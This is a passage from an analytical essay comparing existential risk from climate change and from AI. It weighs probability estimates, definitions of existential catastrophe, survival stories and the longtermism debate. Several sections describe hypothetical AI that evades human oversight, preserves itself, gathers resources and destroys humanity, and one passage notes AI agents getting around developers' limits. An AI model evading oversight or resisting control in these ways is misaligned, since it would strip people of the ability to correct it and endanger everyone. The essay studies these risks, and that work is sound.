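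Climate change could also make a collapse permanent without causing it. Suppose something else, perhaps a pandemic, has a 10 per cent chance of bringing down civilization. Survivors might normally have a 1 per cent chance of never recovering, but a 20 per cent chance in a much hotter world. If the chance of such heat is 5 per cent, warming adds just under one in 1,000 to the chance of permanent loss. The 20 per cent figure could be far too high, because dry or stable regions might still support farming. Halstead accepts that extreme warming would make recovery harder, and this route seems at least as important as the risk of war, which gets more attention.

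### How low are the low estimates?

Halstead built several models of the chance that climate change directly causes human extinction, and struggled to get the result above one in 100,000 over all time. He then modelled the indirect risk, mainly by estimating how much climate change might raise the chance of war between major powers. His best guess for the resulting risk of existential catastrophe was also around one in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above one in 1,000.

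In a simpler estimate, 80,000 Hours supposed that the direct risk of extinction was something like one in 10,000 and guessed that climate change's contribution to other existential risks was at most ten times larger, or about one in 1,000. This upper limit is about the same as Halstead's, though it is a hundred times higher than Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk.

The step from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 is weak. A hazard that could never kill everyone on its own may still greatly affect hazards that could. A breakdown in relations between two nuclear powers kills nobody by itself, but it could be the main reason that billions die. No general rule ties the size of an indirect risk to the size of the direct one. 80,000 Hours also argued that people worried about pandemics should usually work on pandemics instead of climate change, which may be good advice but isn't evidence that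 the indirect risk is small.

A better argument for a low figure, from Halstead, is that the dangers climate change might worsen have indirect effects of their own, which are probably larger than those of climate change. If small groups could make engineered diseases, for example, countries might have to stop trade and travel repeatedly and keep everyone under surveillance. On this view, counting indirect effects raises the estimate for every risk and leaves climate change near the bottom of the ranking.

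This argument is about how the risks rank, and it can be right even if Halstead's best guess of one in 100,000 is much too low. Toby Ord estimates the existential risk from all causes this century at one in six. If climate change increased the rest of that risk by a hundredth, it would add about one in 600, more than 160 times Halstead's figure. Accepting both estimates therefore means believing that climate change makes the other dangers worse by less than one part in 16,000, which is a very confident belief about a century of politics. It is easier to hold if most of the total risk comes from dangers such as AI that have little to do with the climate.

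Halstead warns that numbers like his can give a false sense of precision, since many of the inputs have almost no research behind them. He gives them because people who refuse to estimate still have to decide what to work on, and because explicit numbers make it easier for others to see where they disagree.

### The case in *Climate Endgame*

Luke Kemp, whose criticism of the techno-utopian approach was described earlier, was the lead author of the best-known paper defending the opposing view, *Climate Endgame*, published in the journal *PNAS* in 2022. He and ten colleagues asked whether climate change could end in worldwide societal collapse or eventual human extinction, a subject they called "dangerously underexplored". They gave reasons for concern and proposed a research programme, but they did not estimate a probability.

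Some of their reasons are historical. Climate change played a part in all five great mass extinctions and in the collapse or transformation of many earlier societies. Halstead replies that in the 145 million years since the Cretaceous period began, hot periods and rapid warming have not coincided with ecological disaster. He thinks geography and ecology made life more vulnerable before then. Neither record is much of a guide to how climate change would affect eight billion people who depend on global trade. They have far more ways to adapt than any earlier society, but they depend on more things that can fail at once.

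Kemp and his colleagues also looked at where people would face extreme heat. About 30 million people live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. By 2070, in a scenario with high emissions and rapid population growth, about two billion would. The affected areas would include two nuclear powers and seven laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, and a government under severe strain might lose control of its nuclear weapons or laboratories.

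That projection is less useful as a forecast now that modellers have dropped the scenario it was based on. The argument about weapons and laboratories still holds, but less strongly, because India and Pakistan will become considerably hotter under any likely scenario.

*Assessing climate change's contribution to global catastrophic risk*, a 2021 paper by S. J. Beard and colleagues, including Kemp and Haydn Belfield, describes how separate failures could combine, in the worst case, into a "global systems death spiral". For example, damage to farmland and fisheries might weaken governments, and weak governments might then let people strip the remaining forests or fight over water. This would damage the land further and weaken the next government even more. Analyzing each hazard separately would miss the danger, because no single step looks like the end of civilization.

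The spiral is coherent, but Beard and colleagues offered it as a possibility to investigate and did not show that it was likely. Societies can also interrupt it by importing food, moving people or planting different crops. The hard question is whether many countries would lose the ability to do this at the same time.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke and Justin Ritchie replied in *PNAS* that scientists should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic climate risks. They objected that research already relied too much on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Kemp and his colleagues answered that the risks were plausible and neglected, and that studying them was safe.

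The new scenarios support Burgess and his colleagues on emissions. But Kemp's case does not depend on the highest emissions, because the climate could prove more sensitive than expected and fragile societies could fail with less warming. Both sides can also be right about the research, since scientists ran the highest emissions scenario very often but few of them studied how warming of 3°C or more would affect governments, trade and the chance of war.

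### What a lack of evidence can show

The literature is thin, and no study has shown a likely path from expected warming to the permanent loss of civilization. Halstead treats the lack of such a study as part of the case for a low estimate of the risk, while Kemp and his colleagues think it mainly shows that few people have looked.

The more thoroughly researchers have looked for a path from climate change to existential catastrophe, the stronger the evidence when they find none. Suppose we begin with a 1 per cent belief that such a path exists. If research so far had a 90 per cent chance of finding it, finding nothing should lower that belief to about 0.1 per cent. If the research had only a 10 per cent chance, the belief should fall only to about 0.9 per cent. Scientists have searched thoroughly for a route to runaway warming, so their failure to find one is strong evidence against it.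 They have done much less work on simultaneous failures of food, finance and government, so the lack of findings there is weak evidence.

Weak evidence against a danger is no reason to think the danger more likely. In the second case the belief stays near 1 per cent, where it started, and the main disagreement is about why anyone should start there. Someone who emphasizes that civilization has survived plague, famine and two world wars will start lower than someone who sees it as recent and untested.

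We should also allow for the chance that the model behind a low estimate is wrong. Suppose we are 99 per cent sure of Halstead's one in 100,000, but think the true risk could be one in 20 if he has missed something important. The overall risk is then about one in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that he is mistaken. To be consistent, we have to make the same allowance for every other risk, so the estimate for climate change rises but its rank does not necessarily change.

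The burden of proof also depends on the decision. Uncertainty is a good reason to pay for research, which costs little and may find something, but a poor reason to rank climate change above a danger with a clearer mechanism, since the same argument could be made for almost anything. Kemp and his colleagues were arguing mainly for research. Halstead wanted to tell people which problem to work on next, given how much others were already spending, though he said that society as a whole should spend more on climate change.

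Some of their disagreement would remain even if researchers settled every fact. Kemp and his colleagues define a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. A climate catastrophe of that kind could kill two billion people and still not count as existential under the maturity standard if the survivors' descendants rebuilt. Halstead could therefore be right that climate change is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, while Kemp is also right that a global catastrophe is not very unlikely.

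### "Existential" for whom?

In public debate, people often call climate change an existential threat without having this definition in mind. They may mean a threat to a country or to civilization as we know it, and whether climate change qualifies depends on which they mean.

| What is under threat | What would have to happen | How likely climate change is to do it |
|---|---|---|
| A nation | Its land becomes uninhabitable | Already a present danger for some low-lying islands |
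| Civilization | Societies collapse worldwide, even if people later rebuild | Disputed; hard to estimate |
| The human species | Everyone dies | Extremely unlikely |
| Humanity's whole future, under the maturity standard | Everyone dies, or civilization collapses and never recovers | About 1 in 100,000 on Halstead's best guess for indirect risk, with an upper figure of about 1 in 1,000 |

For low-lying island states, climate change is literally existential. UNEP expects another five to ten centimetres of sea-level rise to double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific by 2050, and salt water is already getting into freshwater supplies. As Anderson notes, UNEP warned in its September report that for these countries "the collapse of habitability has already begun". Surangel Whipps Jr, the president of Palau, spoke of a perilous future that had already arrived. But a nation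 can lose its whole territory, and perhaps its language and government with it, without affecting whether humanity reaches technological maturity.

Bill Gates used the word's widest sense in an October 2025 memo, shortly before that year's UN climate summit. He wrote that climate change would have serious consequences, especially in the poorest countries, but "will not lead to humanity's demise". He urged governments to judge climate policies by how much they improve people's lives, and to give more weight to health and farming in poor countries.

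The evidence supports Gates's claim that climate change won't cause human extinction. But a civilization, or a country such as Palau, can collapse without humanity dying out. His advice about money doesn't follow from that claim either, since someone could agree that humanity will survive and still think that cutting emissions is the best way to protect the poorest people. Gates argues for that advice separately, by comparing what the same money could achieve through vaccines and better crops.

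## Where the definition places AI

Most climate disasters do not count as existential under the maturity standard because the survivors' descendants would probably recover. AI is harder to classify. Some AI disasters would leave nobody to recover, but in several of the worst scenarios a civilization on Earth still reaches technological maturity, though by then people are dead or no longer control it.

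Most of the debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them. An AI is "aligned" if its goals fit those of the people it is meant to serve.

### Sorting the scenarios

In *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of what could kill everyone, ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three ways AI could lead to global catastrophe. People could use it to fight more destructive wars. It could speed up other dangerous research, such as in biology, faster than governments can respond. Or people could lose control of an AGI that plans better than they do. ÓhÉigeartaigh links loss of control most directly to extinction. An AI that treated human oversight as an obstacle might evade it and then, for example, alter the Earth's environment on a huge scale without regard for human survival.

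Pessimists often argue that a very capable AI would try to preserve itself and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. They say most possible goals have no place for human beings, so the AI would compete with us and win. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, found versions of this argument from 12 speakers.

AI could also do permanent harm without killing everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) distinguishes extinction from the collapse of civilization and from a permanent loss of human agency, and says that advanced AI would not necessarily lead to extinction. The table classifies the main scenarios, using "humanity" in Bostrom's broad sense of intelligent life from Earth.

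| Scenario | Existential catastrophe under the maturity standard? | Under Bostrom's full definition? |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone, then breaks down or stagnates | Yes | Yes |
| AI kills everyone and builds a mature civilization with no conscious beings in it | No, if the machines count as humanity | Yes, as a flawed realization |
| AI kills everyone and builds a mature civilization of happy, conscious minds | No, if the machines count as humanity | Depends on the value of their lives |
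| Rulers use AI to stay in power for ever and block new technology | Yes | Yes |
| Rulers use AI to stay in power for ever and reach maturity | No | Yes, if the result is dismal and nobody can undo it |
| AI governs, people live on, and civilization reaches maturity | No | Yes, if the result is dismal and nobody can undo it |
| Humanity gives up advanced AI for good and never reaches maturity | Yes | Yes |

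Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse orders. A regime that used AI systems for this work might never face a mutiny. It would also have good reason to keep improving its technology, because its power would depend on AI, unlike the regime in Bostrom's example of a plateau, which blocks invention. It might well reach technological maturity, so a permanent AI tyranny could be a flawed realization.

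Human disempowerment is even harder to classify. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) distinguishes a loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives, from a loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but may leave people much personal freedom. It counts a loss of autonomy as a failure to survive, but not a loss of control alone. Neither would be an existential catastrophe under the maturity standard as long as technology kept advancing. Whether either would qualify under the full definition depends on how good life would be and whether anyone could change the situation.

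### The AI-successor problem

The AI in the pessimists' argument protects itself and gathers resources, and both behaviors would help it develop advanced technology. So in the extinction scenario that people discuss most, Earth-originating intelligence may well still reach technological maturity. If it did, the deaths of eight billion people would not be an existential catastrophe under the maturity standard, read with Bostrom's sense of "humanity".

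Bostrom avoids this result by counting flawed realizations, such as his civilization of unconscious machines, as existential catastrophes. A future could also go wrong, he writes, if its minds were conscious but far less happy than they could have been, or happy but missing something else that matters. In what he calls an ephemeral realization, a mature civilization starts well but is bound to decay, perhaps because competing machine intelligences evolve in undesirable directions.

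All these conclusions require the kind of value judgement that the maturity standard seemed to make unnecessary. The standard can be applied to AI without such judgements only if it leaves out the outcome that worries people most.

If "humanity" were defined more narrowly, as *Homo sapiens*, an AI that killed everyone would always cause an existential catastrophe, but so would a future in which everybody chose to become a digital mind and was glad to have done so. Cappelen and colleagues treat such a merger as a special case of survival, though they also quote the legal scholar Richard Posner's remark that we think of early hominids as extinct, not as having become us. Ord's phrase "our rightful heirs" gives more intuitive results in both cases, but deciding who is a rightful heir requires a value judgement.

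We may also have to decide without knowing what the machines would be like. Bostrom argues that if an outcome might be terrible on a reasonable view of value, we should treat it as a risk even if it would in fact be harmless. Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that the machines' lives would be worth as much as the human future they replaced, and otherwise they would be worth nothing. Replacement would then destroy half of the future's expected value, the lower of the two cut-offs that Greaves considered reasonable.

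Part of AI's high rank therefore depends on using the full definition. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in ten for unaligned AI and one in 1,000 for climate change. If four-fifths of those AI catastrophes would leave behind a machine civilization that reached maturity, the maturity standard would count only the remaining fifth, a 2 per cent chance, which is still 20 times the figure for climate change. The two risks would be equal only if 99 out of 100 AI catastrophes ended in maturity. On Ord's numbers, the maturity standard greatly reduces AI's lead but probably doesn't reverse the order.

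### When never building AI is the catastrophe

People could also cause an existential catastrophe under the maturity standard by refusing to build advanced AI. Bostrom expects a technologically mature civilization to be superintelligent or to have superintelligent advisers, so a society that could never have either would plateau before reaching technological maturity.

A ban would have this effect only if superintelligence is possible and the ban prevented people from ever gaining the capability to build it. Maturity means getting close to what is feasible, so if superintelligence is impossible, humanity loses nothing by not having it. A society that knew how to build superintelligence quickly and safely, but preferred not to, could also count as mature.

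Suppose launching a superintelligent AI now has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. A moratorium would cut this to 5 per cent, but has a 6 per cent chance of never ending. If we count both extinction and a permanent moratorium as existential catastrophes, the moratorium's total risk is 6 per cent plus 5 per cent of the remaining 94, or 10.7 per cent, which is slightly worse than launching now.

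Taken literally, the maturity standard counts an AI that kills everyone as an existential catastrophe only if the AI does not go on to build a mature civilization. If four-fifths of such AIs would build one, only 2 per cent of immediate launches would count as existential catastrophes. The figure for the moratorium would still be almost 7 per cent, nearly all from the chance of a permanent ban. The standard would then strongly favour the launch, even though the launch is more likely to kill everyone. Few people who use the standard would accept this conclusion, which suggests that they rely on the full definition when they think about AI.

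Bostrom's 2013 paper allows that a permanent ban could still be the right choice. He says one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that would otherwise certainly have happened. A long, happy life on Earth without superintelligence might be such a case if the alternative were certain extinction.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes up the cost of not building AI, but from the point of view of people alive today. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it succeeded, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone immediately, the launch increases life expectancy when:

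(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the extra 1,400 years. If a successful AI only raised life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97 per cent risk, because waiting may make AI safer. In his simplest model of timing, people weigh the yearly fall in AI risk against the chance of dying from other causes while they wait. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level every year, the best time to launch under his formula is after a little over nine years, when the risk is still about 19 per cent.

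A longtermist would wait much longer. If cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, as Bostrom estimates, people should keep waiting until the AI risk has fallen to about one in 100 million. That would take nearly 170 years in this example, ignoring any other existential danger during the wait. The difference between nine years and 170 comes entirely from whether we count people who don't exist yet.

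Bostrom deliberately sets those people aside. In an online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he originally meant to analyze the question from their perspective too, but left that for future work that "might never get done". The paper therefore can't settle how an existential-risk standard should treat AI. It has still angered people who think AI companies are already moving too fast. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads it as mostly in favour of rushing and calls such a position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom summarizes his own position as moving quickly towards the capability, then being ready to pause before using it fully.

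The paper's most relevant warning for the maturity standard is that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. Each new set of leaders might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. Competition would normally break this cycle, but Bostrom thinks the danger is greater under a tightly enforced global agreement because development could not continue anywhere. He also notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban of unlimited duration, still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

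We have little evidence about how likely a pause is to become permanent. A permanent worldwide ban would have to survive every change of government and every temptation to cheat. If Bostrom is right that technological plateaus tend to end eventually, the chance of a permanent ban should be small, but even a small chance matters if the ban reduces AI risk by only a little.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

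People often imagine an AI catastrophe as a single event, such as the release of a system that escapes human control. Ord likewise describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" at which humanity fails. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), calls this the decisive view. She argues that it leaves out accumulative risk, in which smaller harms that would not look existential alone could build up until they passed a critical threshold.

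Researchers usually discuss the harms she has in mind as ethical or social problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which adopts a similar division, lists the erosion of shared knowledge, concentrated power, mass unemployment, value lock-in, and enfeeblement, in which people come to depend on AI for things they could once do themselves. For example, people who no longer trusted any source of information might struggle to notice a few companies or officials taking control of their government.

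If Kasirzadeh is right, adding up the separate risks from each harm will underestimate the total risk. Suppose each of ten social harms from AI would carry a 0.1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe if it happened alone. Assessing them one at a time would give a total of about 1 per cent. If together they weakened society enough to raise the chance to 5 per cent, the separate assessments would miss four-fifths of the risk.

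This argument closely resembles the one in *Climate Endgame* and has the same weakness, which is that a chain of failures can be coherent without being likely. The harms would also have to become permanent, and people might recover their institutions even after a century of unemployment and propaganda.

A comparison of AI and climate change should treat such chains the same way for both. Someone will exaggerate the difference if they include every indirect effect of AI on war and politics but consider only whether heat could kill everyone directly. They could also understate it by treating Ord's one in ten as the whole risk from AI. That estimate covers only unaligned AI, so if someone used an obedient AI to design a deadly virus, the catastrophe would presumably belong under his separate estimate of one in 30 for engineered pandemics.

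### How humanity might survive AI

Cappelen and colleagues ask how humanity would survive AI, whereas most arguments about AI risk focus on how AI would destroy us. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues then describe four ways one of these premises could be false, in which case humanity survives.

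In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard for anyone to build an AI powerful enough to threaten us. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this will happen because AI systems could help improve AI, and because millions of systems only as intelligent as people might be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and many weapons. Data shortages or the limits of present methods might slow progress for decades, but that is short compared with the few thousand years they are considering.

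In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research into more powerful AI. Countries would have to agree that the danger was real and then give up an enormous advantage, each trusting the others to do the same. They would also have to decide what to ban, which is difficult because a line between today's systems and AGI would be vague, while a clearer rule might have to ban all machine learning.

The other two stories allow extremely powerful AI. In the alignment story, the AI's goals keep it from destroying us. Cappelen and colleagues expect conflict because AI systems and people would want some of the same resources and people would try to control the systems. One critic replied that they hadn't shown that this conflict would be destructive. Cappelen and colleagues responded that they doubt humanity could deter an opponent so much stronger than itself.

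Under oversight, people reliably find and disable any AI that intends to destroy them. But every safeguard depends on something that can fail, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and small risks add up over time. If safeguards had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing disastrously each year, humanity would have only about a 5 per cent chance of lasting 3,000 years. AI might help improve the safeguards, but there could still be dangerous periods when new abilities arrived before the means to control them.

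Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table shows what several imaginary people would conclude.

| Person | Technical plateau works | Ban works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
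| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist is nine times as confident in each story as the pessimist, but estimates a risk 6,561 times lower. Cappelen and colleagues think this optimism is unjustified and that the risk is at least 5 per cent. They point out that even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80 per cent chance of saving us must also be at least 75 per cent confident that alignment or oversight will work to keep the risk below 5 per cent.

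The method makes people state their assumptions, but it doesn't supply the numbers. It also depends on the list of stories being complete, as Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge. If there were a fifth way to survive, with a 50 per cent chance of working when the others failed, every figure in the last column would halve.

The moderate optimist thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that a ban saves humanity. Cappelen and colleagues count this outcome as survival. If the ban were permanent and kept humanity from maturity, the maturity standard would count it as an existential catastrophe, four times as likely as destruction by AI. The technical plateau story doesn't raise this problem if powerful AI is impossible, since humanity could still reach the feasible maximum.

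### Comparing the estimates

Ord is one of the few people who have estimated the risks from AI and climate change in the same exercise, and his two estimates cover the same outcome and period. The other well-known estimates come from separate projects.

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about the future of their field. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. Half of respondents gave a chance of 5 per cent or more on the question discussed in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

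The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting shorter-term events, to debate and revise their forecasts together. Its main results covered AI, nuclear war and disease, but included no separate figure for extinction from climate change.

| Estimate | Who made it | Outcome | Period | AI | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
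| Ord, 2020 | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 1 in 10, from unaligned AI | 1 in 1,000 |
| Halstead, 2022 | One climate researcher | Extinction caused directly | All time | None | About 1 in 100,000 at most |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters and AI specialists | Human extinction | By 2100 | Medians of 0.38% and 3% | None |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Depends on the question | Half gave 5% or more | None |
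| Cappelen and colleagues, 2026 | Three philosophers | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy | A few thousand years | At least 5% | None |

AI has the higher figure in every comparison we can make in the table, but the sizes of the gaps mean little because the estimates cover different periods and outcomes. A steady risk of one in 10,000 a year adds up to about 1 per cent over a century and 26 per cent over 3,000 years, so two people who agreed about the yearly risk could give figures that differ by a factor of 26. Counting more outcomes also raises the figure. Cappelen and colleagues include a permanent loss of autonomy, which the forecasters in the tournament did not count.

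Because of the successor problem, the choice of definition matters more to someone whose estimate of AI risk is lower than Ord's. If the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent for AI extinction is right and we keep Ord's one in 1,000 for climate change, AI no longer ranks above climate change under the maturity standard once about three-quarters of AI extinctions end in a mature machine civilization. This comparison is only illustrative, because the two sources estimate different outcomes.

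ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites a 2008 survey of specialists in global catastrophic risk, who put the chance of extinction from all causes before 2100 at 19 per cent. That is close to Ord's one in six, and in both estimates most of the risk comes from new or future technology. The agreement is some evidence that Ord's view was common among researchers, but weaker evidence that it is correct, because Ord and the specialists may have drawn on the same books and arguments.

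### What the numbers rest on

Climate researchers can test their physical models against temperature records and evidence from past climates. Halstead's final figures still depend on judgement about war and recovery, but the physical evidence makes some of the worst cases, such as runaway warming, look extremely unlikely.

Assessing the risk from AI requires judgement from the beginning. Nobody has a record of earlier species that built superintelligence, and nobody can work out from physical laws what such a system would want. Researchers can study present systems, but must then guess how far the results apply to much more powerful ones.

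ÓhÉigeartaigh says extinction risks are hard to estimate because some events are extremely rare, some have never happened, and some involve several dangers acting together. AI is hard to assess mainly because it has no precedent, and climate change mainly because its dangers interact. He notes that Ord claimed only that his figures were the right order of magnitude, and he thinks it reasonable to regard them as partly guesswork. If Ord's figure for AI were ten times too high and his figure for climate change ten times too low, both risks would be one in 100.

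That exact combination of errors seems unlikely. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Thorstad criticized Ord's estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics as too high. Halstead's figures for climate change are also well below Ord's. If they are right, the gap between AI and climate change is larger than Ord thought, unless he overestimated the risk from AI by even more.

### Can the estimates share a scale?

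A sceptic might say that these probabilities don't belong in the same table. A forecast of warming comes from models that people can check, while a 10 per cent chance of AI catastrophe may be little more than a guess. Listing them together could make the guess look as reliable as the forecast.

Surveys don't necessarily solve this problem. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought many of its questions assumed that AI was an existential threat. Scientific American reports that some questions required people to suppose that machines could already outperform humans. People answering such a question estimate the risk if such machines exist, which may be much higher than the overall risk. If someone gives a 10 per cent chance of disaster in that case but thinks such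 machines have only a 50 per cent chance of being built, their overall estimate of the risk from such machines is 5 per cent.

About 20,000 researchers were invited to take the survey, and only around one in seven responded. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to respond. But 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

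Published arguments may also give a distorted picture of opinion. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observes that critics have often made their case in the media, while academics have given their arguments much less attention. A count of papers that estimate AI risk would therefore underrepresent people who think the question is misguided and never try to answer it.

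Bostrom answers the general objection by saying that people have to act on the evidence they have. In his example, you have no statistics on whether a particular cave contains a hungry lion, but you still have to decide whether to go in. Likewise, a government that refuses to compare AI with climate change still has to divide its money between them, and the division will imply some view of which danger is greater.

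This is a good reason to use one scale, but new evidence should change some estimates more easily than others. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 20 per cent would estimate it at the average, about 10 per cent. If research showed that the lower figure was right, the estimate would fall a hundredfold, to Ord's figure for climate change. A good physical model leaves less room for such a change, at least in the part of the estimate it covers.

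We can also test the comparison by applying the same method to climate change and writing survival stories for it: emissions stay moderate, the climate proves no more sensitive than expected, farming adapts, governments avoid a nuclear war, and any survivors rebuild. If each story had a 90 per cent chance of working when the others failed, the risk would be one in 100,000, which happens to match Halstead's best guess for indirect risk. At 50 per cent each, it would be about 3 per cent, half the moderate optimist's figure for AI. Ranking AI higher therefore depends on better grounds for confidence in the climate stories than in the AI ones. Physical evidence provides such grounds for the first two climate stories, but much less for the last two.

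### What recent AI progress can show

AI systems have kept improving quickly in 2026. This is mainly evidence against a technical plateau, and it has a limited effect on the total risk. If the moderate optimist lowered the chance of a plateau from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, the risk of destruction would rise from 6.25 per cent to 11.25 per cent. Even if the chance fell to zero, the risk would only double to 12.5 per cent, because the other three stories would still have to fail.

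Evidence about how AI systems behave bears more directly on alignment and oversight. If an AI agent gets around its developers' limits, that shows their methods don't always work on present systems, but not that a future system would try to kill everyone or would succeed. If the developers noticed and stopped it, the incident is also some evidence that oversight can work, though a more capable system might have hidden what it was doing.

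Accidents could also change the chance of a ban. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety system stops it, nobody sees a disaster, and development continues until a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040. They suggest that a visible accident might have led people to ban the research in time. They recommend preparing to use any accidents that occur, including near misses, to argue for a ban, but they don't conclude that we should let accidents happen. Someone using the maturity standard would have to ask whether such a ban would ever end.

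## The objection that it neglects present people and survivable disasters

Many people think it is wrong to rank a possible AI catastrophe far above a climate disaster that could kill a billion people. Some think the ranking misjudges how bad the disaster would be. Others object that it ignores who caused the disaster and what they owe the victims, or that it draws attention and money away from people who need help now. These complaints need separate answers, because a standard could measure harm accurately and still lead governments to spend money badly.

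### "Mere ripples"

Torres accuses longtermists of trivializing the worst events in history. In the Current Affairs essay, Torres quotes Bostrom's 2002 remark that disasters such as the world wars and the Black Death are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres then compares the 40 million civilian deaths of the Second World War with Bostrom's later estimate that the future could contain 10⁵⁸ simulated people. Torres says this reasoning implies that we shouldn't be too concerned even if climate change kills billions, as long as the survivors can still fulfil humanity's potential.

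Even if we count only biological humans on Earth, forty million is one part in 250 million of Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future people. But forty million deaths are terrible, and they are just as bad whether the future holds that many people or none, though a larger future gives us more to lose in other ways.

Bostrom wrote the passage to explain why people are badly prepared for existential risks. Wars, earthquakes and epidemics have happened many times, so societies have learned about them by trial and error, which nobody can do with extinction. He calls these events tragic for the people affected, and he had already said that a disaster is not acceptable just because it is endurable. His main point is that none of them decided the fate of the species, but he also says that they have not "significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness". That may be true as a proportion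 of everything people have ever felt, but no single murder would be significant by that measure either.

*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* accuses Torres of quoting Bostrom selectively. Torres cites a later paper in which Bostrom calls a collapse that humanity survives "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". According to *Response*, Torres leaves out the next sentence, where Bostrom suggests perhaps we should regard both a collapse and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". *Response* adds that someone who calls one event a genocide and another a murder isn't saying that murder is fine.

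This is a good answer to the charge that longtermists deny the harm, but it doesn't help much when someone has to choose between preventing a survivable disaster and slightly reducing an existential risk. Torres imagines two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other very slightly raises the chance that 10¹⁴ future people will exist. Greaves and MacAskill have calculated that, with that many lives to come, cutting the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. Torres says that by this calculation they would have to flip a coin, and that if the second button were even slightly more effective, they would have to press it and let a million people die.

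Most people would probably press the first button, but the case doesn't show why. The buttons differ both in whether the people are alive yet and in whether the benefit is nearly certain or extremely unlikely. Suppose the second button instead removed a one-in-1,000 chance that everyone would die tomorrow. It would then save eight million living people in expectation, and many who had chosen the first button might switch. Part of the objection is therefore to betting on tiny probabilities, and a longtermist can also refuse to make such bets.

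*Response* also objects that Torres treats conclusions that philosophers draw from stated assumptions as practical advice. For example, Torres quotes a sentence by Bostrom that puts reducing existential risk far above every other priority, but omits its opening words, "for standard utilitarians". This matters because Bostrom is not a utilitarian. But someone who adopts the maturity standard and ranks risks by expected value has accepted most of the assumptions behind that conclusion.

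The philosopher Peter Singer is closer to longtermists than Torres is, since he is a utilitarian and takes seriously the idea that our choices could determine whether people ever settle the galaxy. Yet in *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) agrees with Torres that viewing current problems in terms of existential risk can "shrink those problems to almost nothing". He also worries that it could justify almost anything that improved our chance of spreading beyond Earth. He points out that Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of a communist future to justify their crimes, although Marx never imagined a regime terrorizing people in his name. Singer doesn't suggest that any current longtermist would accept atrocities.

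Readers of an online copy of Singer's essay thought this argument proved too much. One pointed out that someone could have told the young Singer not to count the suffering of billions of farm animals, in case a fanatic used the number to justify genocide. Another said that people should discuss a dangerous but true view carefully rather than reject it.

They are right that Singer hasn't shown the ranking to be false. But his warning is a good reason to limit what people may do to reduce existential risk, because expected value alone sets no limits. Another reader suggested an absolute rule against actively committing an atrocity, even to prevent a larger one. Someone could accept this rule and still use the maturity standard to decide which risks deserve the most work.

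### The destruction of a people

Bostrom's 2002 paper classifies genocide as a "local terminal risk". It is terminal for the people destroyed, as he says it was for several American Indian nations, but local because the rest of humanity survives. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that this sets the threshold for existential risk far too high. People who commit genocide want to permanently remove some ways of being human from the earth. The chapter treats this as already a permanent limit on humanity's potential, which would fit Bostrom's own definition.

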